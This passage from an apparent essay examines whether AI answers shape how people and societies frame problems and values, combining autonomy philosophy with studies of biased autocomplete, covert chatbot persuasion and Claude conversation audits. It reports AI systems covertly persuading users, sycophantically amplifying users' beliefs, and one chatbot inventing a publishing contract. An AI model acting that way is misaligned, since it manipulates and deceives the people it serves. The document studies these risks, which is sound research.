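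How often moral change depends on concepts is disputed. Hopster and colleagues distinguish a weak thesis, that it often does, a moderate thesis, that it always does, and a strong thesis, which adds that the concepts themselves must change. They find the moderate thesis plausible but don't try to prove it. The difference affects how much control a society can have. If the moderate thesis is right, every moral change involves people applying a word such as "duty" or "fair" to a new case, and others can object when they do. If only the weak thesis is right, some values change through habit alone, which gives people less to object to.

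An AI answer can also supply the concept along with the facts. Residents who keep reading about the "cost of congestion" learn to see a delay as a loss that somebody inflicted on them. A public proposal led Japan to debate brain death for decades, but a concept that spreads through private conversations may never get that kind of debate.

### When a value is a person's own

Most philosophical work on what makes a value one's own is about individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two families of conditions for autonomy. Competency conditions cover the abilities people need to govern themselves, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the values people act on are their own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's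 own if she wants it to move her to act. But she might want this only because someone else trained her to.

The philosopher John Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a person lacks autonomy with respect to a value if she would disavow it on learning how she acquired it. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would reject the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. But a person can dislike how she came to be who she is and still be autonomous. She may think that her parents were too strict, for example, and still accept the character she developed under them.

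Christman adds two requirements. The person must be able to change the traits she rejects, which an unwilling addict cannot do however well he understands his addiction. Her reflection must also be free of influences that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that gave her almost no chance to raise questions.

Critics think this is too permissive. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, objects that it rules out only deep alienation from a value and barely addresses the many people who are uneasy with a value but don't want to be rid of it. A review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, because the reflection is hypothetical, someone who had never examined her life could count as fully autonomous, as long as she would have been content with what she found.

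Suppose a resident believes that a city's first duty is to keep people moving. She learns that she picked up this belief over two years of asking a chatbot about her commute, and that road engineers had written most of the pages it retrieved. She might be appalled, or she might decide that the engineers had a point, in which case the value is hers by Christman's test. So showing that people learned their values from AI isn't enough to establish the fifth premise.

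She can apply the test only to a change she knows about. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose that being able to become aware of a shift in one's values is a basic condition of authenticity. They were writing about professionals who use AI to support decisions. They fear for both competence and authenticity, but consider the loss of authenticity harder to repair. Removing the system may sometimes be enough to restore a skill, but someone whose values have changed may resist changing them back.

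### Whether the test works for a society

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats autonomy in this sense as belonging to individuals, not to "groups or peoples". Competency still applies fairly well to societies. To be competent, a society needs reliable statistics, people who can interpret them, a press that reports mistakes, and institutions that can act on what they learn. Authenticity is harder to apply because a society has no single mind to look back on the change.

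Adding up individual verdicts doesn't solve this. Every resident might be content with her own view of traffic after learning how she came to hold it, while none of them realised that all the other views had disappeared from the city. If some residents disavowed the view and others kept it, the city would still need a procedure for reaching a verdict. The population also changes, and people who grew up after the shift never held the older values, so they can't compare the view they learned with one they remember.

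Testing a change of values by hypothetical reflection is riskier for a society than for a person. If the test is what someone would think on reflection, other people can answer for her, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes. A minister could claim, without asking the public, that it would approve if it thought the matter through. A society therefore needs actual reflection, through inquiries, arguments and votes that include the people who object. Christman comes close to this view in his later work, where he holds that the reflection citizens need develops through public deliberation.

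His requirement that people can change what they reject applies directly to societies. Residents who regret a motorway after building half their city's suburbs along it are in much the same position as the unwilling addict, because they can't easily change what they reject.

A society also cannot examine everything all the time. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided in its favour, her partner may well be shaken. A country that voted on its basic rights every year would probably weaken them too. A reasonable version of the test for a society is whether people would keep a value after learning how it had spread and arguing about it with those who disagreed, while they were still able to give it up. Passing this test requires most of what deliberative control requires.

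### A teacher, a missing bus and a perfect adviser

A good teacher changes what a pupil cares about. A boy who took up the violin to please his mother may, after three years with the right teacher, love music for its own sake. He could not have given informed consent to this change beforehand, because he did not yet understand what he would come to love. Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions shape values on purpose. Aristotle defended this practice when he argued that moral education should train desire through habit.

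The boy passes Christman's test easily. A grateful member of a cult might pass the main part too, and she fails the whole test only because her education gave her so little chance to raise questions. A good teacher's pupils learn enough to disagree with the teacher, and some of them do. Researchers could check whether people learn enough from an AI system to disagree with it by asking those who have learned about an issue from one system to argue against what it told them.

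In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to explain adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have without realising why. For example, if a city cut its evening buses thirty years ago, its residents may now say in a survey that they have no use for them. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with the Stoic practice of deliberately training oneself to want less.

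Christman's test handles some of these residents well. They would see that they lost interest in buses only because there were none, and would want the buses back. The test has more difficulty with people who still accept severe restrictions after reflecting on them. Some philosophers conclude that a person who accepts her own oppression cannot be autonomous, whatever she thinks about it. But then philosophers are deciding for people which ways of life are acceptable. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, replies that it is unclear whether the victims in such examples could reflect freely.

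A city can sometimes find out whether residents support a policy or are only resigned to it by making the alternative available again. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose after drivers had lived with it, which might have been resignation. But the city switched the charge off at the end of July 2006 and residents voted in September, when they could have kept the roads free by voting no. They approved the charge, which was better evidence of support than a survey taken while it was running.

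AI answers could encourage adaptive preferences if they mentioned only remedies that seemed realistic, because a resident who never hears about trams won't miss them. The same system could undo such a preference by telling her about a city the size of hers that built a tram line.

In the last case, the adviser has no flaws. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an AI that understands human values perfectly and ask why it should not choose the questions that scientists study. Scientists and funders already choose most of these questions with little input from the people affected, so the AI might well serve the public better.

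Heidari and Mohseni accept that possibility and still want people to choose. They argue that a community decides what it cares about partly by deliberating, so its values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Even an AI that could predict an election with certainty could not replace it, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They would welcome an AI that aggregated people's preferences and proposed an agenda, provided people set the standards and kept real authority to reject its proposals. They concede that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, and that full deliberation is too demanding for routine choices.

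The comparison with elections is strongest where people disagree about goals. It is weaker for matters like the timing of a traffic light, which nobody needs to vote on. It is also weaker where delay leads to deaths, since a patient may care more about getting a cure than about who chose the research. Heidari and Mohseni accept that speed may come first in an extreme emergency.

The perfect adviser would probably pass Christman's test. If it chose what the community valued, people could learn everything about the process and still have no reason to disavow the values behind the choices. Their values would be their own, but the adviser would be making the decisions. A society could therefore lose control even if the fifth premise were false.

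### When approval proves little

Both Christman's test and a public vote rely on people's own judgment of how they have changed. If AI answers also shaped the standards people use to judge, their approval is weak evidence that the change was their own. For example, a resident who learned from a chatbot that saving time matters most may well judge the chatbot by how much time it has saved her.

This circularity is an old problem. Critics of Frankfurt's account pointed out that manipulation or oppression can taint people's judgments about their desires as much as the desires themselves. Testing each judgment with a further one leads to an infinite regress.

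Engineers face this problem too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how hard it is to define success for a system that can change what its users want. Judging the system by what users wanted beforehand would count the violin teacher as a failure, while judging it by what they want afterward would count any completely effective manipulation as a success. The choice between these standards depends on which changes are legitimate, which is what the engineers needed to know in the first place.

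Some evidence suggests that approval is a poor guide in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one of the study's examples, someone knows that a local forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, to put economic needs first. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

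The finding has limits. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and even the most common kind of severe potential harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to AI. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Those users still judged what they had done by their own standards.

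One way to avoid the circle is to judge the process that changed a person's values instead of relying on her approval of the result. Torture and intimidation discredit even a sincere endorsement, and an observer can identify them without asking her what she thinks. This test works well for a chatbot that lies, or one that a planning department has secretly set up to promote a bypass. It is less useful when a chatbot's answers are accurate but keep drawing on the same subset of the facts, because no single exchange is improper.

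Somebody also has to decide which processes are improper, and AI may have influenced that decision. This is less of a worry for rules much older than AI, such as the rule against deceit. Franklin and colleagues point to people's preferences about how their preferences change. A society could record these before a new AI system arrives and use them as a standard later, though it would be holding people to views they might have had good reason to revise.

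Researchers could also explain to both heavy users of AI and non-users how a view of traffic had spread, and ask each group whether the city should keep it. If non-users approved of the view as often as heavy users did, it would be harder to argue that AI had produced the approval. The groups will differ in age, income and much else, so an experiment that paid randomly chosen users to stop using AI for several months would be more convincing.

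A clear difference between AI users and non-users would not show which group was right, since the non-users learned their standards from television, school and their neighbours. Non-users may also pick up AI's frames second-hand, from articles and speeches that other people wrote with it. As more of them do, the comparison will get weaker, which is a good reason to record people's values and reasons soon.

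For a society, it may be more useful to ask whether people who rejected the new value could say so in public, find others who agreed and get the decision reopened. Observers can check this without relying on people's statements that they approve of the change. But a lack of dissenters is hard to interpret. Almost nobody in rich countries now argues for sending young children down coal mines, because people have good reasons to oppose it. In another case, there might be no dissenters because nobody could think of the alternative, even though they were free to propose it.

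These replies can't prove that a value is a society's own, but they limit what the circularity objection can prove. The objection gives a reason to discount a society's approval of its new values. It doesn't show that the values are not its own, and it applies just as much to anyone who approves of how their parents raised them.

### Choices that only look like choices

A society could hold consultations and votes, permit every kind of dissent, and still be losing its ability to choose. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) develops this possibility from the work of the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used "opting" for big decisions that transform a person, are hard to reverse and leave that person aware of the life they did not choose. Ji contrasts opting with conversion, in which coercion pushes people into new values, and with drift, in which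 people commit themselves in small steps without noticing. The illusion of opting arises when AI leaves the outward signs of choice in place while people lose the capacity to form, question and revise their goals.

One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and named a place to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took them by train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou. Ji's other case is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, even as AI removes entry-level jobs in the field.

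A city could drift in a similar way. Its residents ask AI systems for advice, respond to a consultation and vote between an eastern and a western bypass. Afterwards, they all remember choosing. One possible check is to ask them what they gave up. People who really faced a choice can usually name the alternative they rejected, but these residents might name only the other bypass and no alternative to building one.

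Ji makes a conceptual argument and does not measure whether anyone's capacity to choose has weakened. The guard believed a series of fabrications, and the student's difficulty comes mainly from the job market, so neither case isolates the effect of accurate advice. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to, but argues that AI is different because it can condense scattered influences, which people could still revise, into a single quick path that feels self-chosen. That may be true, but somebody would have to test it by comparing AI advice with the advice people got before.

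Ji proposes three remedies. AI systems should make clear what they cannot predict and which values their recommendations depend on. Their advice should fit people's circumstances, including how much room they have for error, since a bad recommendation does the most harm to people with little money and few others to ask. Organisations should also keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and help people return to options that the recommendation closed off. A council could apply the last idea by recording the options it rejected and setting a date to reconsider them.

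### How AI advice could improve reflection

AI advice might also help people find values they would endorse after more thought. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue and breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving, but tells himself he feels only a friend's concern. An adviser who asked about the cold sweats might have helped him recognize sooner that he loved her, while one who agreed with everything he said would have helped him keep deceiving himself.

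Public debate could benefit in similar ways. A planning committee could ask an AI system for the best objection that none of its members holds. Parents who want a safer crossing but cannot afford a consultant could get help putting their case in the council's terms. The values that such advice unsettles may not deserve much protection. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power has shaped many people's preferences about work, care and obedience. Shielding those preferences from new influence would also preserve the effects of that unequal power.

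The design of AI systems probably affects whether a change of values is still a society's own. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding friction that prompts people to reflect on a suggestion before they adopt it. Kanwal and Tran want developers to aim for influence that people endorse on reflection and that leaves them more capable.

The hopeful case is circular in the same way as the worried one. If users report that a system has helped them discover what they valued all along, their approval is no better as evidence than the approval of people whom a system has misled. It would count for more if they could explain their reasons without the system's help and still held the value after arguing with someone who rejected it. People also tend to value different things. Longer reflection may bring them to agree on some questions, but if a system really helped a thousand residents work out what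 they cared about, their lists would probably not all be the same.

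## Whether people adopt the frames that AI systems offer

The second premise of the argument is that people adopt the frames in AI answers and keep using them as their own. The most direct test would compare how people describe a problem weeks after they read differently framed answers, and it would be easy to design.

Most experiments have measured attitudes instead, by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "the city should build the bypass". But attitudes and frames can change independently. A resident might warm to the bypass after talking to a chatbot and still think the real problem is too many cars. She might also come to see the problem as a shortage of roads but oppose this bypass because of its price. A few studies have measured behaviour, such as giving money away, which reveals even less about how someone sees a problem. Attitude experiments are still relevant,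 because if AI systems hardly moved opinions even when researchers told them to, they would be unlikely to accidentally change how people see problems.

### Suggestions that finish a writer's sentence

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

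Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, an OpenAI model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who saw these suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text.

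Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions changed less, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan some possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the suggestions may make one side's points come to mind more easily, which would be close to framing in Entman's sense. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

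In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who had a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote without one didn't change. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

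The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). This may be because a warning tells people to distrust what they read without giving them the arguments they are missing. Williams-Ceci's team suspects that a warning may need to appear next to each suggestion.

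These assistants were more one-sided than a commercial product would normally be, and the researchers measured opinions and attitudes, only in the short term. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) came closer to frames in *Reactive Writers* by looking at which ideas ended up in people's writing. They analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant, and interviewed 19 writers straight after they finished, while playing back a recording of each writer's session.

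Many writers had not worked out what they wanted to say when the first suggestion appeared. They read it, decided whether they agreed, and built on it. Essays were much more likely to cover a topic if the suggestions raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control, since they could edit anything. Someone writing to the council about traffic could end up with a letter about road capacity and believe that focus was her own idea.

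This is good evidence that people take up ideas from an assistant while they write, but it doesn't show that they keep them. The assistant also continued whatever the writer had already typed, so some of the match could come from the writer's influence on the assistant. The assistant was based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and people may respond differently to the far more fluent systems they use now.

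### Summaries above the search results

Reading an AI search summary is closer to asking an AI system what a problem is. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or middle of the page.

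Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction of their framing by about 0.25 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the middle of the group to above about 60 percent of it. Summaries about harms also moved people's intentions and policy support by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The effects of the benefit summaries on intentions and policy support were too small to distinguish from zero, although the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant either.

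A summary about harms changed attitudes more when it was at the top of the page, and the search company can choose that placement without changing the text. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue and on those who trusted AI more. This fits what the Swedish audit of writing help suggested, that a model's default matters most to people who don't already have a view.

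Stressing harms over benefits is a clear case of framing. But survey participants were asked for their opinions, not to describe the issue, and each answered after seeing, only once, a page that someone else had chosen. People who search for themselves can scroll past the summary or open several links.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence in a setting much closer to daily life. They built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations.

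The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot used by 1,422 people to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. Everyone else used an ordinary version. As part of the final survey, the researchers also assigned 632 of these people to a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About four in five of them took the survey.

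The eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The margin of error for the 1-point shift includes zero.

The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of people in the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument moved those who did receive it by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but they moved no further. The sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words in a conversation, compared with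 212 in the open one.

Timing also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a participant might have seen her last hint weeks before the survey. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for a hint within the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. The researchers did not randomise these groups, but the pattern suggests that the effect of hints faded within days. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect built up.

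This is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot can slowly change a population's opinions through remarks that nobody notices, but it is weaker evidence about frames. The chatbot had to covertly introduce a subject that its users had not raised, and it rarely had an opening to do so. But a resident who asks what is wrong with the city's traffic gets a frame every time, and it runs through the whole answer. The chatbot was also meant to reverse a view that most users already held, while someone who has never thought about the causes of congestion has no view to defend. This second difference may not matter much, though, since the hints worked no better on people with weak views than on people with strong ones.

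A pilot study on the same platform was more like the traffic case. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave half of them the benefits of social media for mental health without volunteering the harms, and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version drew on real arguments and research, so its slant came largely from what it left out. It moved answers by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced version, about five times the effect of the basic income hints and half that of the open conversation. This result is probably the better guide to the effect a one-sided answer can have on a subject people ask about.

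People noticed the hints to some extent. The stealth group were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that theirs was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that noticing this might also weaken the persuasion. They cite a 2026 study by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, which found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion. That result is more encouraging than the failed warnings about autocomplete. A remark about basic income in a chat about household bills probably stands out more than a suggested ending to a sentence about fracking. A frame that fits the user's question should stand out even less.

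*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI has shown in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is a fair challenge to predictions of AI-driven elections, but it concerns deliberate persuasion. People could still pick up a frame from ordinary answers without anyone trying to persuade them.

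### How far open persuasion can go

The upper end of the range comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds on British policy questions. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. AI still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

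The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely tell which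 partners had made more false claims.

An ordinary answer about traffic may have the same features. A model that treats congestion as a shortage of roads can list a dozen true facts about lanes, bottlenecks and capacity in a few seconds. Its effect is likely to be smaller than that of a model told to persuade, because it has no such instruction and won't press the point if the user changes the subject. But if the volume of claims matters, a long, well-informed answer built on one frame could be more persuasive than a short one, while also looking more trustworthy to a fact-checker.

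*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but it is hard to inspect 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. A person could check a few and still not notice that all 37 address the same question.

### How much of the effect lasts

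Adoption also requires that people go on using a frame after the conversation ends. Several of the experiments have no later measurement.

| Experiment | What it measured | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, autocomplete | Attitude | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment | No follow-up |
| Xu and colleagues, search summaries | Attitude | About 0.25 standard deviations | No follow-up |
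| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hints | Attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | No follow-up |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | Attitude | 0.36 standard deviations | No follow-up |
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | Attitudes and beliefs | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after about nine |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy debates | Attitude | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
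| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Behaviour | 21 pence out of £1 | Nothing detectable after about four and a half months |

In studies that followed up with participants, most of the effect had faded. Even the most persuasive AI systems kept only about a seventh of their influence on policy attitudes. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so rapid fading is not unique to AI. If changes in how people frame problems fade like changes in attitudes, one conversation will rarely have a permanent effect on how someone sees a problem.

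Frames might last longer than changes in attitude, however. The pilot on social media included a question about whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. Eight weeks later, when the overall effect had become statistically uncertain, people who had heard the one-sided case were still less likely to say yes. By the last survey, about a week later, the difference on this question had also shrunk and become uncertain. One question out of five is weak evidence, but it fits the possibility that changes of opinion fade sooner than changes in what people believe about the underlying facts.

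In both follow-ups, the influence had also stopped, either because the researchers switched off the one-sided instruction or because the conversation ended. A resident who asks about her commute every week would keep receiving the same frame, so the effect during use may matter more than how quickly it fades afterwards. The eight-week experiment came closest to testing this and found no build-up over time, but it tested brief mentions of a subject that most users seldom discussed. A more relevant experiment would randomly assign each person one framing for the model to use throughout, then have them ask it about one local problem for several months.

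### Experiments on framing itself

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide how to change American defence spending while talking to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot was neutral, and two others framed the decision in terms of particular values. The researchers controlled the content to test whether framing could influence people without misinformation or open partisanship. People who talked to the value-framed chatbots made significantly different budget choices from those who talked to the neutral one. But some people whose values clashed with the frame held more firmly to their original preference.

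The experiment shows that a frame can change a decision, at least on one subject and in an exercise with no real budget. It doesn't show that anyone adopted the frame. A participant might choose a larger budget because the chatbot has just made her think about a particular value, and still describe defence spending in her old terms the next day. The people who resisted also matter, because the premise assumes that the public absorbs frames fairly readily.

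In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) asked people to produce frames themselves. They illustrate reframing with an office where employees complain that the lifts are too slow. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but a designer who treats the problem as a frustrating wait can improve the waiting area. The researchers gave 280 people with design experience one of three difficult problems and asked for new ways of seeing it. Some worked alone. Others used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate frames directly, chat freely or work through a nine-step method. Fifteen participants who had shown a good grasp of reframing then rated the frames for novelty and usefulness.

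People's frames were no better with the model than without it. Among designers who used the model, those who understood reframing well came up with more novel frames than those who did not, but there was no clear difference between these groups among designers working alone. Less experienced designers felt less in control when they used the model.

The study measured how good the frames were, not where they came from, so its results are not evidence against people adopting AI frames. Designers could have copied every idea from GPT-4o and received the same ratings. Comparing their frames with the model's suggestions would show how much they had borrowed.

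The result is more relevant to the hope that a chatbot will help people see a problem afresh. It does not support that hope, especially for people with little practice, who probably include most residents with an opinion about traffic. But the experiment took place in August 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Researchers would need to repeat it before drawing conclusions about the systems people use today.

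### When a prediction changes the choice

AI systems can also affect what people think they are free to do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both.

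Taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B, because the contents could no longer change. Yet in the first study, 41 percent of people gave up the dollar when an AI system had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had determined the box's contents. In the second study, the shares were 42 to 45 percent with the AI system and 15 percent with a random process. Across the two studies, the supposed prediction, which no AI had actually made, multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

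Naito and Shirado think that some participants treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had already predicted. If they took both boxes, the AI would have foreseen it and Box B would be empty, so it seemed better to leave the dollar. Some philosophers consider this reasoning sound, and the researchers don't call it irrational. But it persisted even when it cost people money. In the fourth study, participants made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For one of two randomly assigned groups, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31 percent of that group still took only Box B and got nothing.

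The researchers measured choices between two boxes and did not ask people which futures they had considered, so the "narrowed futures" in the title are an interpretation. Predictions from human experts also produced the effect. In the third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 27 percent of cases after an AI prediction, 37 percent after a human expert's and 11 percent with no prediction.

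The finding is still relevant to adoption. The AI system had not recommended anything or revealed its prediction, so this was not cognitive surrender, in which people accept an AI system's answer without checking it. If residents read an AI system's forecast that people in their city will keep driving whatever the council does, some of them may start to treat that future as settled, even though it is partly up to them. A transport expert's forecast could have the same effect, but residents can ask an AI system for forecasts about far more of their lives than they would take to an expert.

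### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations to see what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Changing her behaviour, losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, or choosing to defer to somebody else is not enough by itself.

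A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing over moral judgments to the AI. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one step.

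Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' cautious figure for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

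Users typically brought a belief, such as a suspicion that someone was persecuting them, and the AI system agreed with growing enthusiasm rather than imposing its own view. This is an extreme form of the mirroring that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found when they changed the wording of political questions. It can do serious harm, but it strengthens the frame people already had.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and no distorted value judgments. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

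Regret is an even less reliable measure for value judgments, because it identifies people who have rejected a change. Somebody who has fully adopted a new value has nothing to regret, so the more complete the adoption, the less likely this method is to find it. The zero is therefore very weak evidence about whether people take on values from AI.

The rating scheme may also miss accurate answers that leave out other explanations. It counts biased information as a moderate risk, but an answer that correctly explains congestion as a shortage of roads would probably pass unless the rating model detected the omission. That model came from the same developer as the chatbot and may well miss the same explanations. The researchers found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. They could not say why, and the kind of people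 who leave ratings may have changed.

The study examines single conversations, but people adopt frames over months. To detect adoption, researchers would need volunteers to share their conversations and, at regular intervals, describe the same few public problems in their own words. They could then check whether each person's descriptions moved closer to what their chatbot had said, and whether the change lasted after the person stopped asking it about those problems.

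## Whether AI makes a society see problems in fewer ways

The argument's third premise is that a society ends up with fewer frames once its members adopt the ones AI systems offer. Experiments on individuals can't establish this, because people can change their views without moving towards the same one. Suppose half of a city's residents blamed traffic on narrow roads and half on planning rules, and a chatbot persuaded everyone to switch sides. Every resident would have changed their mind, but the city would have the same mix of views as before.

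### What a variety of frames is good for

John Stuart Mill argued that people can approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing from those who hold every variety of opinion about it. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article that reviews research on AI and variety, builds on Mill's argument. It also cites a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which groups of varied problem solvers outperformed groups made up of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tended to use similar methods, so they got stuck in the same places. The solvers were simulated agents, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson later argued that the theorem behind the result is trivial once stated correctly. But the mechanism is plausible. For example, five road engineers may know more about traffic than anyone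 else in the city and still all overlook that its schools and offices open at the same hour.

People also differ in how they group things before they try to solve a problem. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which Native American (Menominee) children often grouped animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological type. Predicting what will happen to a pond if the beavers leave requires grouping by habitat, and tracing an inherited disease requires grouping by biological type.

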